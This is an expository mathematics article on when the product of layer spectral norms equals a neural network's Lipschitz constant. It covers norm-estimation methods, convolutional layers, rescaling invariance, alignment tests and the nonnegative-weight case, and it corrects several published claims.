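# When the spectral-norm bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant is exact, and how tight it is in practice

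## The spectral-norm bound and how to compute it

The Lipschitz constant of a neural network is the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 5, two inputs 0.1 apart have outputs at most 0.5 apart. The constant matters when a small change in the input must not cause a large change in the output, for instance in an image classifier that someone may try to fool by changing an image imperceptibly.

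Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, and no known method does it efficiently for large networks. An upper bound takes very little computation. Each weight matrix has a spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and for common activation functions the product of these norms over all layers is an upper bound on the constant. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a product of 26.78 for a small three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. A slower method based on convex optimisation gave an upper bound of 17.88 for the same network, so the product is larger than the true constant. For other networks the two are equal, and much of the work on this subject is about telling which case applies.

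In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues proposed the layer-by-layer product as a measure of instability in the paper that named adversarial examples (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). They already called it conservative, in a passage that Kuang and colleagues quote.

### From the weights to the product bound

A feed-forward network with L layers alternates matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function:

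f(x) = W_L σ( W_(L−1) σ( … σ(W₁x + b₁) … ) + b_(L−1) ) + b_L

The W's are the weight matrices, the b's are vectors called biases, and the activation function σ acts on each entry separately. The commonest choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. A two-by-two example will serve for the rest of this section. Let W₁ have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), let W₂ have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 3), and leave out the biases. With ReLU the network computes

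f(x₁, x₂) = ( 2·max(x₁, 0), 3·max(x₂, 0) ).

The Lipschitz constant, or true constant, is the smallest number Lip(f) for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ Lip(f) · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y,

where the bars denote ordinary Euclidean length. For the example it is 3. Neither coordinate ever grows by more than that factor, and the inputs (0, 1) and (0, 2), one unit apart, go to (0, 3) and (0, 6).

The Lipschitz constant of a single matrix is its spectral norm. For example, the matrix A with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) maps the unit circle to an ellipse whose half-axis lengths are the singular values of A. These are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA, which has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25) and eigenvalues 45 and 5. The singular values are therefore √45 ≈ 6.708 and √5 ≈ 2.236, and the spectral norm is the larger one, ‖A‖ ≈ 6.708. A stretches vectors most in the direction (1, 1), which it maps to (3, 9). The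 spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value, so ‖W₁‖ = 2 and ‖W₂‖ = 3 in the small network.

To get from single matrices to the whole network, consider the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. It describes what the network does to very small steps away from x. By the chain rule,

J(x) = W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) ⋯ D₁ W₁,

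where each D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of the activation functions at x. The list of all these slopes is the activation pattern. For ReLU every slope is 1 or 0, and the pattern simply records which neurons are on and which are off. The bound now takes two lines:

‖J(x)‖ ≤ ‖W_L‖ · ‖D_(L−1)‖ · ‖W_(L−1)‖ ⋯ ‖D₁‖ · ‖W₁‖

≤ s^(L−1) · ‖W_L‖ · ‖W_(L−1)‖ ⋯ ‖W₁‖

The first line holds because the spectral norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their spectral norms. The second holds because no entry of any D exceeds s in absolute value, where s is the largest absolute slope of the activation function. The right-hand side is the product bound, which some papers call the trivial or naive bound.

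For ReLU and tanh, s equals 1 and drops out of the bound, but for the sigmoid it is 1/4. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) points out that earlier work gave the sigmoid's constant as 1. With three hidden sigmoid layers, that error makes the product bound 64 times larger than the correct value would, whatever the weights are.

The two lines bound the Jacobian at each input, but the Lipschitz constant also covers pairs of inputs that lie far apart. The constant equals the supremum of ‖J(x)‖ over all inputs x where the network is differentiable. It is at least the supremum because, near any such x, the network stretches some short steps by a factor of almost exactly ‖J(x)‖. It is at most the supremum because the change in output from x to y is the sum of the changes over short steps along the straight line between them, and each step is stretched by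 at most the supremum. Luo and colleagues state this result for differentiable functions with one output. It also holds for ReLU networks, because the points where they are not differentiable have zero volume, and a line that runs along such points can be shifted by an arbitrarily small amount so that it no longer runs along them.

The restriction to differentiable points matters because a Jacobian computed at other points can overstate the Lipschitz constant. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its true constant is 1. The network has two hidden neurons, with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and −1. Each weight matrix has norm √2, so the product bound is 2. At x = 0, neither neuron has a well-defined slope. Setting both slopes to 1 gives a "Jacobian" of 1 + 1 = 2, which equals the bound, but the function's slope is 1 everywhere. No open region of inputs turns both neurons on. The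 true constant of a ReLU network is the largest ‖W_L D_(L−1) ⋯ D₁ W₁‖ among the activation patterns that do occur on some open region.

The tightness ratio is the true constant divided by the product bound. It lies between 0 and 1, and the network attains its bound when the ratio is 1. The function just described has ratio 1/2. The two-by-two network has the same ratio, with a true constant of 3 and a bound of 2 · 3 = 6, but for a different reason. Its first layer stretches the first coordinate most, and its second layer stretches the second coordinate most. Exchanging the entries 1 and 3 in W₂ would raise the true constant to 6, equal to the bound.

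### Computing the norm of one layer

For a dense matrix of moderate size, a standard singular value decomposition computes the spectral norm to machine precision. It is probably the right choice for computing the product bound of a trained dense network. However, it is slow to repeat at every training step, so most code uses power iteration.

Power iteration starts from a random vector v, replaces it with AᵀAv, rescales the result to length one and repeats. Multiplying by AᵀA scales the part of v along the top singular direction by σ₁² and the part along the next by σ₂², where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values of A, so v gradually aligns with the top direction. The estimate of the norm is ‖Av‖. It approaches the norm from below, because the norm is the maximum of ‖Av‖ over all vectors of length one. An unconverged estimate is therefore a lower bound on the layer's norm and does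 not guarantee an upper bound.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) add in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that the method can fail if the starting vector is perpendicular to the top direction. For the matrix A, starting from (1, −1) gives the same direction every round, so the estimate stays at 2.236, a third of the true norm. A random starting vector is almost never exactly perpendicular to the top direction, but one that is nearly perpendicular delays convergence, as do top singular values that are close together.

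Gram iteration, which Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) introduced for neural networks in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, comes from the other side. Its starting point is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of all squared singular values, and so it is never below the largest of them. Replacing A by AᵀA squares every singular value, which makes the largest one dominate the sum; taking the matching root at the end undoes the squaring. After t − 1 such replacements the result is

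( σ₁^(2^t) + σ₂^(2^t) + … )^(1/2^t),

an upper bound at every stage. Both methods are short enough to follow by hand on A, with power iteration started from (1, 0):

| Estimate | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| first | 5.0000 | 7.0711 |
| second | 6.6717 | 6.7288 |
| third | 6.7077 | 6.7083 |
| exact norm | 6.7082 | 6.7082 |

Power iteration is less accurate on larger matrices. On 100 random matrices of size 2000 by 1000, Delattre and colleagues found that its estimate of the spectral norm was on average 3.3% too low after 10 rounds and still 0.14% too low after 100. Ten rounds of Gram iteration gave estimates less than 0.001% too high and took about a fifth as long as the 100 rounds of power iteration. These errors compound in the product bound. If the estimate for each of 20 layers were 3.3% too low, the product would be about half of its correct value.

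Errors in code can cause worse failures. Tobler and colleagues examined a published program that uses these norms to certify predictions by guaranteeing a distance within which no change of the input alters the predicted class. They took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last, which leaves the product of the norms unchanged. But once the weights were small, a faulty normalisation step in the program's power iteration made it return tiny constants. The program then certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and safe against changes of length 1.58, yet the researchers found successful attacks of that size on 8,682 of those images. Their replacement uses Gram iteration in exact rational arithmetic, adds an allowance for every truncated digit, and comes with a machine-checked proof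 that the result is an upper bound.

### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights, the kernel, over an image. This is a linear map, so it has a matrix, but with 64 channels in and out and images of 56 by 56 pixels, that matrix has about 40 billion entries. Reshaping the kernel into a small matrix and computing the norm of that matrix does not give the norm of the layer.

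The difficulty of computing the layer's norm depends on how the edges of the image are padded. If the image wraps around (circular padding), the Fourier transform splits the layer's matrix into one small block per frequency, and the norm is the largest of the block norms. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (Margaryan and Hamelryck, 2026) stores the weights as Fourier coefficients from the start, which gives exact norms with little extra computation. Image networks usually pad with zeros instead, and then the split is no longer exact. For example, the kernel (1, 1, 1) on a one-dimensional signal of four numbers has norm 3 with circular padding, because it triples a constant signal. With zero padding, the numbers at the ends lack a neighbour, and the norm falls to 1 + 2cos 36° ≈ 2.618.

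A recent upper bound covers both kinds of padding and does not depend on the size of the image. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, treat the kernel K as a four-way array: output channels, input channels, height h and width w. Its tensor norm ‖K‖σ is the largest absolute value one can get by multiplying K along its four sides with four complex vectors of length one. If T is the layer's big matrix, then for a kernel that moves one pixel at a time

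‖K‖σ ≤ ‖T‖ ≤ √(hw) · ‖K‖σ.

The upper bound follows from looking at the layer one frequency at a time. At each frequency, the layer multiplies the height and width sides of K by two vectors of lengths √h and √w. Maximizing over all vectors of those lengths can only give an equal or larger value, so it gives an upper bound. For the kernel (1, 1, 1), the bound is √3 · √3 = 3. This is exact for circular padding and 15% too high for the four-number signal padded with zeros.

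Grishina and colleagues measured the ratio of their bound to the layer's norm on random kernels and on ResNet18, a standard image classifier. They compared their bound with an older one by Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi, which takes the smallest spectral norm among four reshapings of the kernel and multiplies it by the same √(hw).

| Layers | Tensor-norm bound ÷ norm | Older bound ÷ norm |
|---|---|---|
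| random kernels, 3×3 | 1.01–1.04 | 1.65–1.73 |
| random kernels, 7×7 | 1.04–1.13 | 2.60–2.65 |
| ResNet18, first layer, 7×7 | 1.82 | 3.53 |
| ResNet18, 3×3 layers | 1.01–1.43 | 1.12–2.15 |
| ResNet18, 1×1 layers | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These figures are good for one layer, but the errors multiply across a network. The product of the ratios for the twenty ResNet18 layers is about 15 for the tensor-norm bound and more than 900 for the older one. (ResNet18 also has skip connections, so its own bound is not a plain product, and these numbers only indicate the scale.) Some of the looseness that people attribute to the product bound may therefore come from using inexact layer norms. The tightness ratio defined above assumes exact norms.

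The search for ‖K‖σ is related to power iteration and also approaches the maximum from below. It can stop at a local maximum, so Grishina and colleagues advise several restarts. The theorem guarantees that the computed value is an upper bound only if the search has found the true maximum. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) gives a safer method when a proof is necessary. It extends Gram iteration to zero padding, stays above the norm at every step and converges to it, but the kernel nearly doubles in width and height each time. *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026) still takes its certifiable bound from that work.

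Some layers have a stride of 2, meaning that they move the kernel two pixels at a time, so they compute only a quarter of the outputs they would at stride 1. This removes rows from the layer's matrix, which can't raise its norm. For the first layer of ResNet18, Delattre and colleagues listed 15.91 in their 2023 paper, while Grishina and colleagues give 8.2 as the exact value. The two papers' values for the three strided 3×3 layers also differ, by factors of 1.7 to 1.9. Stride probably explains these differences, since the papers nearly agree on the other layers. The higher values are still valid upper bounds, but the four discrepancies multiply to about 11.

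### One function, many product bounds

Even with exact norms, the product bound is not a property of the function that the network computes. ReLU satisfies ReLU(ct) = c·ReLU(t) for every positive c. One can therefore multiply the incoming weights and the bias of a hidden neuron by c, divide its outgoing weights by c, and leave every output of the network as it was. Diagonal rescaling does this to any or all neurons of a layer, each with its own factor. In matrix form, with C the diagonal matrix of the factors,

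W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) = (W₂C⁻¹) ReLU(CW₁x + Cb₁).

Rescaling the first hidden neuron of the two-by-two network by a factor c gives diagonal matrices with entries (2c, 1) and (1/c, 3). The function stays the same, with true constant 3. The product bound is 6 for c = 1 and 2000 · 3 = 6000 for c = 1000. For c = 0.4 the norms are 1 and 3, so the bound equals the true constant. One can also search for factors that tighten the bound in larger networks.

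Kuang and colleagues' Theorem 2.4 states that every ReLU network has an equivalent one with an arbitrarily large product bound. They argue it for generic weights, but the argument needs only that some hidden layer has a neuron i with a nonzero incoming weight and another neuron j with a nonzero outgoing weight, and that the remaining matrices are nonzero. Multiplying neuron i's incoming weights and bias by c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. The norm of the first matrix is then at least c times the original length of its row i, while the norm of the second is at least the length of its column j, which does not change. The product of the two norms therefore grows without limit as c does, so the tightness ratio of the same function can come arbitrarily close to zero.

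Rescaling can lower the product bound only if the factor differs between neurons. When all neurons of a layer share one factor, as in the halving and doubling that misled the certification program, one norm rises as the other falls and their product stays the same. Rescaling a layer with a single neuron therefore never changes the bound. Kuang and colleagues give the example y = ReLU(1000x) followed by z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, z is always 0 and the true constant is 0, but the product bound is one million however the hidden neuron is rescaled.

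## How to test whether the bound is attained

A ReLU network can fall short of its product bound for only two reasons. Its layers may each stretch a different direction most, as in the two-by-two network, or no input may turn on all the neurons involved, as with ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). One can often check for both without computing the Lipschitz constant.

### Following one vector through the layers

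Take a network with two weight matrices and an activation function whose slopes lie between 0 and 1, such as ReLU or tanh. At an input x the Jacobian is W₂DW₁, and every vector v of length one satisfies

‖W₂DW₁v‖ ≤ ‖W₂‖ · ‖DW₁v‖ ≤ ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁v‖ ≤ ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

The Jacobian reaches the product bound only if all three inequalities are equalities for some single v. They are easiest to check starting from the right, where v enters the network.

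For a unit vector v, ‖W₁v‖ equals ‖W₁‖ if W₁ stretches v as much as it can stretch any vector. Then v is a top input (right) singular vector of W₁, and W₁v = ‖W₁‖u, where the unit vector u is the matching output (left) singular vector.

Next, D must preserve the length of u. The squared length of Du is the sum of dᵢ²uᵢ² over all hidden neurons, where dᵢ is the slope at neuron i. Every slope is between 0 and 1, so this sum equals 1 only if dᵢ = 1 for every neuron with uᵢ ≠ 0, which means Du = u.

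Finally, W₂ must stretch u as much as it can stretch any vector, so u must be a top input direction of W₂. In a deeper network the same steps repeat from layer to layer, which gives two conditions:

- Alignment: the top output direction of each matrix is a top input direction of the next.
- Slopes: at one common input x, the slopes in every hidden layer preserve the length of that direction.

For ReLU, the slope condition requires every neuron where the direction is nonzero to be active. For tanh, whose slope is 1 only at zero, those neurons must all receive an input of exactly zero. If a matrix has several top singular directions, the conditions need to hold for only one sequence of directions through the network. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, approaches its largest slope but never reaches it, so the Lipschitz constant can equal the bound even though no input attains it. In that case,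 the two conditions apply to the limiting slopes.

In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) require each activation layer to map the top output direction of one matrix to the top input direction of the next. Slopes between 0 and 1 can do this without shortening the vector only if the two directions already coincide. The requirement can therefore be split into two conditions, that the directions coincide and that the activation layer leaves their shared direction unchanged.

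Suppose the first-layer matrix W₁ has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Its top input direction is (1, 1)/√2, which it maps to a multiple of (1, 3). Setting W₂ to the single row (1, 3) therefore aligns the layers. At x = (1, 1), the hidden neurons receive 3 and 9, so both are on. The Jacobian there is 1·(3, 0) + 3·(4, 5) = (15, 15), with norm 15√2 ≈ 21.2. The product bound is √45 · √10 = 15√2, so the network attains it.

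Changing W₂ to (1, −3) leaves the product bound at 21.2 but breaks the alignment. The nonzero Jacobians are now (3, 0), (−12, −15) and (−9, −15). The longest, (−12, −15), occurs when only the second neuron is on. Its norm is 19.2, so the tightness ratio is 0.91.

For most ReLU networks, the two conditions give an exact test. If every matrix has a single top input direction, up to sign, and no hidden layer's top output direction has a zero entry, then the slope condition requires one input at which all hidden neurons are on. While they are all on, each neuron receives a linear function of x plus a constant. A linear program can therefore maximize the smallest of these values, and the condition holds if the maximum is positive. Computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but in this case it is easy to decide whether it equals the product bound. If a top output direction has zero entries, the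 corresponding neurons may be on or off, and in a deep network there may be exponentially many patterns to try.

The smallest value must be strictly positive. Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024), in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*, search over inputs and slopes together, and require each neuron's slope g (0 or 1) and the value t it receives to satisfy (g − 1/2)·t ≥ 0. Both slopes satisfy this inequality at t = 0, so their problem gives only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the bound is 2 and the constant is 1.

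### A cheap test for alignment

Alignment can be tested without looking at singular vectors. If the layers align, the product matrix W_L ⋯ W₁ stretches v by the full product of the norms, so

‖W_L ⋯ W₁‖ = ‖W_L‖ · … · ‖W₁‖.

The same argument, with every D equal to the identity, proves the converse. The left-hand side is the linear-network norm, the Lipschitz constant the network would have without its activation functions. If it is smaller than the product of the norms, the network does not attain its bound, whatever its biases are. For the two-by-two network, W₂W₁ is diagonal with entries 2 and 3, so the linear-network norm is 3. The product bound is 6, so the network does not attain it.

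The test requires one chain of matrix multiplications and one more spectral norm. Rounding and unfinished iterations can distort the comparison. Power iteration underestimates the norm until it converges, so stopping it early on the linear network's product matrix can make an aligned network seem to fail. To prove a failure, one can use Gram iteration, which overestimates the norm, for the product matrix and power iteration for the single layers. If the product matrix's estimated norm is still smaller than the product of the layers' estimated norms, the layers do not align.

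When a network fails the test, the norms of the products of neighbouring weight matrices help to locate the cause. Alignment requires ‖W₂W₁‖ = ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖, and likewise for every later pair, but a network can satisfy all these equalities without being aligned. With W₁ = diag(1, 0), W₂ the identity and W₃ = diag(0, 1), every pair passes, but the product of all three is zero. This can happen only if some matrix has more than one top direction.

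A network may also fail the test only because of how its weights are scaled. Diagonal rescaling changes the norms of the individual matrices but not the product W_L ⋯ W₁, because the factors cancel between neighbouring matrices. For example, the two-by-two network passes if its first hidden neuron is rescaled by 0.4. No rescaling can bring the product bound below the linear-network norm, ‖W_L ⋯ W₁‖.

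The size of the shortfall carries some information too. Write q for the linear-network norm divided by the product of the norms. Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, build their upper bounds on the identity ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2. In terms of slopes, D is the average of the identity matrix and a diagonal matrix S with entries between −1 and 1. For two weight matrices this gives

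‖W₂DW₁‖ = ‖½W₂W₁ + ½W₂SW₁‖ ≤ ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖,

so the tightness ratio is at most (1 + q)/2. In the example with W₂ = (1, −3), q is 0.825 and the limit is 0.912, only just above the actual ratio of 0.906.

With L weight matrices, the same expansion has 2^(L−1) terms of equal weight, and only one of them is certain to be small. The limit becomes 1 − (1 − q)/2^(L−1), which is at least 0.9375 for five matrices. In a deep network, a small q therefore shows that the bound is not exact, but not that it is loose. Combettes and Pesquet get a tighter upper bound from the expansion by keeping mixed terms such as ‖W₃W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖. They drew 1,000 random networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 neurons, and 3 outputs. On average, q was 0.37 and their upper bound was 0.67 of the product bound. Maximising the Jacobian norm over all combinations of slopes, whether or not any input produces them,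 gave 0.45 of the product bound on average, so the tightness ratio of these networks is at most 0.45 on average.

Scaman and Virmaux calculated how loose the bound can be when neighbouring layers are not aligned at all. They assume that each matrix has one dominant singular value and that the top directions u and v of neighbouring layers are independent and random. Each hidden layer then multiplies the bound by at most the largest value of |Σ dᵢuᵢvᵢ| over all slopes dᵢ between 0 and 1. In a wide layer, about half of the products uᵢvᵢ are positive and half negative, and their absolute values add up to about 2/π. The products cancel if every slope is 1. Setting the slopes to 0 for the negative products leaves half of 2/π, or 1/π ≈ 0.32. Five weight matrices give four such factors, so the product bound is at least π⁴ ≈ 97 times too large.

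In networks constructed to fit these assumptions, with 100 neurons per layer, a refined bound fell with depth at about this rate. Trained networks fit the assumptions less well, because the top singular directions of their layers are not independent, as Luo and colleagues also note, and the other singular values are often not negligible. The factor of 1/π per layer is better read as how loose the bound can be in a worst case than as a prediction for a trained network.

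### The smallest examples

A network with one input, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases can show the test succeeding, failing and misleading. Let all four weights be 1 or −1. Both weight matrices then have norm √2, so the product bound is 2 for every choice of signs. Reversing the sign of the input or the output does not change the Lipschitz constant, so there are only four cases to consider.

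| Input weights | Output weights | Function | Linear-network norm | True constant, ReLU | True constant, tanh | True constant, absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | σ(x) + σ(x) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | σ(x) − σ(−x) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | (1, 1) | σ(x) + σ(−x) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | σ(x) − σ(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for attaining the bound. The network σ(x) − σ(−x) passes because its layers align, with (1, −1)/√2 as the shared direction. Both entries of that direction are nonzero, so with ReLU the network would need both neurons on at once to attain the bound. This never happens without biases, but a bias of 1 on each neuron would turn both on near x = 0. With tanh and no biases, the same weights give 2·tanh(x), whose slope at x = 0 is 2, equal to the bound.

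In a tanh network of any depth without biases, every activation has slope 1 at x = 0, so the Jacobian there is W_L ⋯ W₁. The slope condition is therefore always satisfied, and the network attains its bound if and only if its weights pass the linear-network test.

The absolute value behaves differently because its slopes, 1 and −1, can reverse the sign of individual entries without shortening a vector. In σ(x) + σ(−x), the top output direction of the first layer is (1, −1)/√2, and the second layer stretches (1, 1)/√2 most. At any positive x, the slopes 1 and −1 turn the first direction into the second, so the network attains its bound of 2 although its linear-network norm is 0. The test is therefore valid only if the slope cannot approach the negative of its largest value, which rules out the absolute value and the sine.

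The product bound uses only the fact that no slope exceeds 1 in absolute value. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives this as the intuitive reason why the bound can be so conservative for ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid, whose slopes are never negative. This fully explains the gap for σ(x) + σ(−x). The bound must also hold when σ is the absolute value function, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 2, so it can't be less than 2. With ReLU, the constant is only 1.

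### The linear-network norm is not a lower bound

The linear-network norm can exceed a network's Lipschitz constant, although several papers state that it is a lower bound. For the function σ(x) − σ(−x) from the table, the linear-network norm is 2, but the true constant is 1 with ReLU and 0 with the absolute value.

The mistake seems to come from misreading Combettes and Pesquet. They prove that the linear-network norm is at most each of two estimates, and that both estimates are at most the product bound. They call each estimate "a Lipschitz constant" of the network, meaning any L that satisfies the Lipschitz inequality, not necessarily the smallest. The linear-network norm is therefore a lower bound on their estimates. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), both estimates equal 2, as the theorem requires, and the true constant is smaller.

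Zhou and Schoellig (2019), in *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures*, cite this work for the claim that the linear-network norm bounds the true constant from below, and use it to argue that the constant of a random network grows exponentially with depth. For ReLU, their conclusion probably holds with a correction. In a random layer of width n whose weights have standard deviation σ, about half of the neurons are off at a fixed input, so the layer multiplies the squared length of a vector by σ²n/2 on average instead of σ²n. The growth is still exponential, but the calculation guarantees it only for σ above √(2/n). For layers of 20 neurons, this threshold is 0.32, compared with the 0.22 that Zhou and Schoellig give.

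The error matters more in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019), which introduced LipSDP. This method uses convex optimisation over matrices to compute an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, called a semidefinite bound. For digit classifiers with five hidden layers, the results came close to the linear-network norm, which the paper calls the "naive lower bound". Fazlyab and colleagues concluded that the true constants must be close to it too. This does not follow, because the linear-network norm is not always a lower bound, and the true constants may lie well below both numbers.

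LipSDP's upper bounds remain valid, and comparing them with the linear-network norm is still informative. A semidefinite bound of this kind holds for every activation function with slopes between 0 and 1, including the identity, so it can never be less than the linear-network norm. LipSDP was therefore close to the best possible result for a method that uses only the range of the activation function's slopes. Determining how close it came to the true constant requires a real lower bound.

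Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* that the Jacobian norm inside any linear region of a ReLU network is a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. A lower bound is therefore easy to get by computing this norm at many inputs and keeping the largest value. The norm of the linear network obtained by removing the ReLUs is a valid lower bound only if it is the Jacobian norm of a region that exists, for instance if some input turns on every neuron.

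For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, half of the linear-network norm is always safe. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, a network f without biases satisfies

f(x) − f(−x) = W₂W₁x.

The inputs x and −x are 2‖x‖ apart, so the true constant is at least ½‖W₂W₁‖. Biases do not affect this lower limit, because they change the outputs by a bounded amount, which becomes negligible relative to ‖x‖ for large x. Combined with the upper limit from the averaging argument, this puts the tightness ratio of such a network between q/2 and (1 + q)/2. The ReLU networks in the table reach both limits for q = 1 (ratios of 1/2 and 1) and for q = 0 (ratios of 0 and 1/2). No better limits in terms of q alone are possible.

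Even this guarantee fails with two hidden layers. If the first layer computes y = ReLU(1000x) and the second computes ReLU(−1000y), the output is always 0, so the true constant is 0, but the linear-network norm is one million.

### Where the looseness begins

In their Theorem 2.1, Kuang and colleagues show that the product bound is exact for a single layer x ↦ σ(Wx + b) if W is a generic square matrix, which excludes special cases such as matrices without an inverse. A single layer has no next matrix to align with, so it is enough to find an input at which every neuron has its steepest slope. If σ is steepest at z₀, that input is the solution of Wx + b = (z₀, …, z₀), which exists because W is invertible. The Jacobian there is σ′(z₀)·W, and its norm is the product bound. If the activation function comes before the matrix, as in x ↦ Wσ(x + b), the bound is exact for every W because x can be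 chosen so that every neuron receives z₀.

The bound can therefore be loose only when the network has a weight matrix on each side of the activation function. Kuang and colleagues show that it can already be loose in this case, with examples in which the true constant is zero.

The restriction to square matrices matters because the bound can be loose even for a single layer if it has more neurons than inputs. The equation Wx + b = (z₀, …, z₀) has a solution for every b only if the rows of W are linearly independent, which is impossible in such a layer. For example, the layer x ↦ (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) has one input and two neurons. Its weight matrix has spectral norm √2, but the layer's Lipschitz constant is 1 because only one neuron is on at a time.

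The weight matrix of a layer that maps 784 pixels to 100 neurons generically has linearly independent rows, so some input puts all 100 neurons at their steepest slope. A network with one such hidden layer therefore meets the slope condition automatically. Its Jacobian at that input is W₂W₁ for ReLU or tanh, so the linear-network norm is a valid lower bound, and the network attains its product bound exactly when it passes the linear-network test. A second hidden layer removes this guarantee because its inputs are limited to what the first layer can produce, which after a ReLU is vectors without negative entries.

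If the columns of W₂ are perpendicular to each other and equally long, W₂ stretches all vectors by the same factor. Every direction is then a top input direction, so W₂ aligns with any W₁. This is one reason to train with orthogonal layers.

It is not enough that the nonzero singular values of each matrix are equal. A matrix with a single row or column has only one nonzero singular value, so all the matrices in the table qualify, and yet two of the four networks fail to align. The difficulty is that a matrix may also send some directions to zero. If all nonzero singular values are equal, the top output directions of W₁ fill a space whose dimension is the rank r₁. Only those that W₂ does not shorten can continue, which removes at most n₁ − r₂ dimensions, where n₁ is the width of the hidden layer and r₂ the rank of W₂. Repeating this through the network shows that an aligned direction must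 exist if

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_L > n₁ + n₂ + … + n_(L−1),

that is, if the ranks add up to more than the hidden widths. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs meets this condition at full rank, since 100 + 10 > 100. A network that widens from 10 inputs to 50 neurons and narrows again to 10 outputs does not. The networks in the table miss it by one, with 1 + 1 = 2.

Equal singular values are sufficient under this condition, but not necessary. To attain the bound in general, a network needs only one direction that every layer stretches fully. For example, diag(2, 1) and diag(3, 1) share such a direction, and their product has norm 2 × 3 = 6. Kuang and colleagues' Theorem 2.5 can give the opposite impression because it states that the product bound is exact only if each matrix has equal singular values. But the theorem covers only square matrices without activation functions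 whose product is the identity, and such a network has to preserve the length of every vector.

The slope condition must still hold when alignment is automatic. For example, the three matrices I, −I and I, where I is the identity, stretch every direction equally, so alignment is automatic, and their product bound is 1. But a ReLU network with these weights and no biases computes ReLU(−ReLU(x)), which is zero for every x, so its Lipschitz constant is 0.

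## Weight signs and the Perron-Frobenius theorem

Both conditions for attaining the bound depend on the signs of the weights. If no weight is negative, some inputs turn on every ReLU neuron that affects the Lipschitz constant, so the constant equals the spectral norm of the product of the weight matrices. This can be far below the product of the matrices' spectral norms, but rescaling the neurons makes the two equal.

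### Top directions of nonnegative matrices

These results rest on the Perron-Frobenius theorem, which describes matrices without negative entries. Only two parts of it are necessary here, and only for a symmetric matrix M:

- If M has no negative entries, some eigenvector for its largest eigenvalue has no negative entries either. This is the Perron vector.
- If all entries of an eigenvector of M are strictly positive, it belongs to the largest eigenvalue.

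For the first part, the largest eigenvalue λ is the maximum of vᵀMv over all vectors v of length one, and any v that reaches the maximum is an eigenvector. Replacing the entries of v by their absolute values keeps the length at one and can't lower vᵀMv, which is the sum of all Mᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ, so some maximizer has no negative entries. For the second part, let v be this Perron vector and let Mz = μz with z strictly positive. Since M is symmetric, μ(v·z) = v·Mz = Mv·z = λ(v·z). Since v·z is positive, μ = λ.

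A weight matrix W is usually not symmetric, but WᵀW is, and its top eigenvector is the top input direction of W. If W has no negative entries, neither does WᵀW, so by the Perron-Frobenius theorem W has a top input direction v with no negative entries. The output direction Wv/‖W‖ then has no negative entries either. If every entry of W is strictly positive, both directions are strictly positive and unique up to sign.

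### The exact constant for nonnegative weights

When every input to a ReLU network with nonnegative weights and any biases equals t, increasing t without bound eventually turns on each neuron connected to the input by a chain of positive weights. Every other neuron receives a constant, so whether it is on doesn't affect the Jacobian. For large t, the Jacobian is therefore W_L ⋯ W₁, and the true Lipschitz constant is at least the linear-network norm.

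It is also at most the linear-network norm. Slopes between 0 and 1 can only lower the entries of W_L D_(L−1) ⋯ D₁ W₁ compared with those of W_L ⋯ W₁, and no entry becomes negative. Lowering the entries of a matrix in this way can't raise its norm, because the matrix with the larger entries stretches the other one's Perron vector at least as much. Hence

Lip(f) = ‖W_L ⋯ W₁‖.

So for these networks, an NP-hard problem reduces to multiplying a chain of matrices and computing one spectral norm. The linear-network norm is also a valid lower bound for these networks, which Zhou and Schoellig assumed for networks in general.

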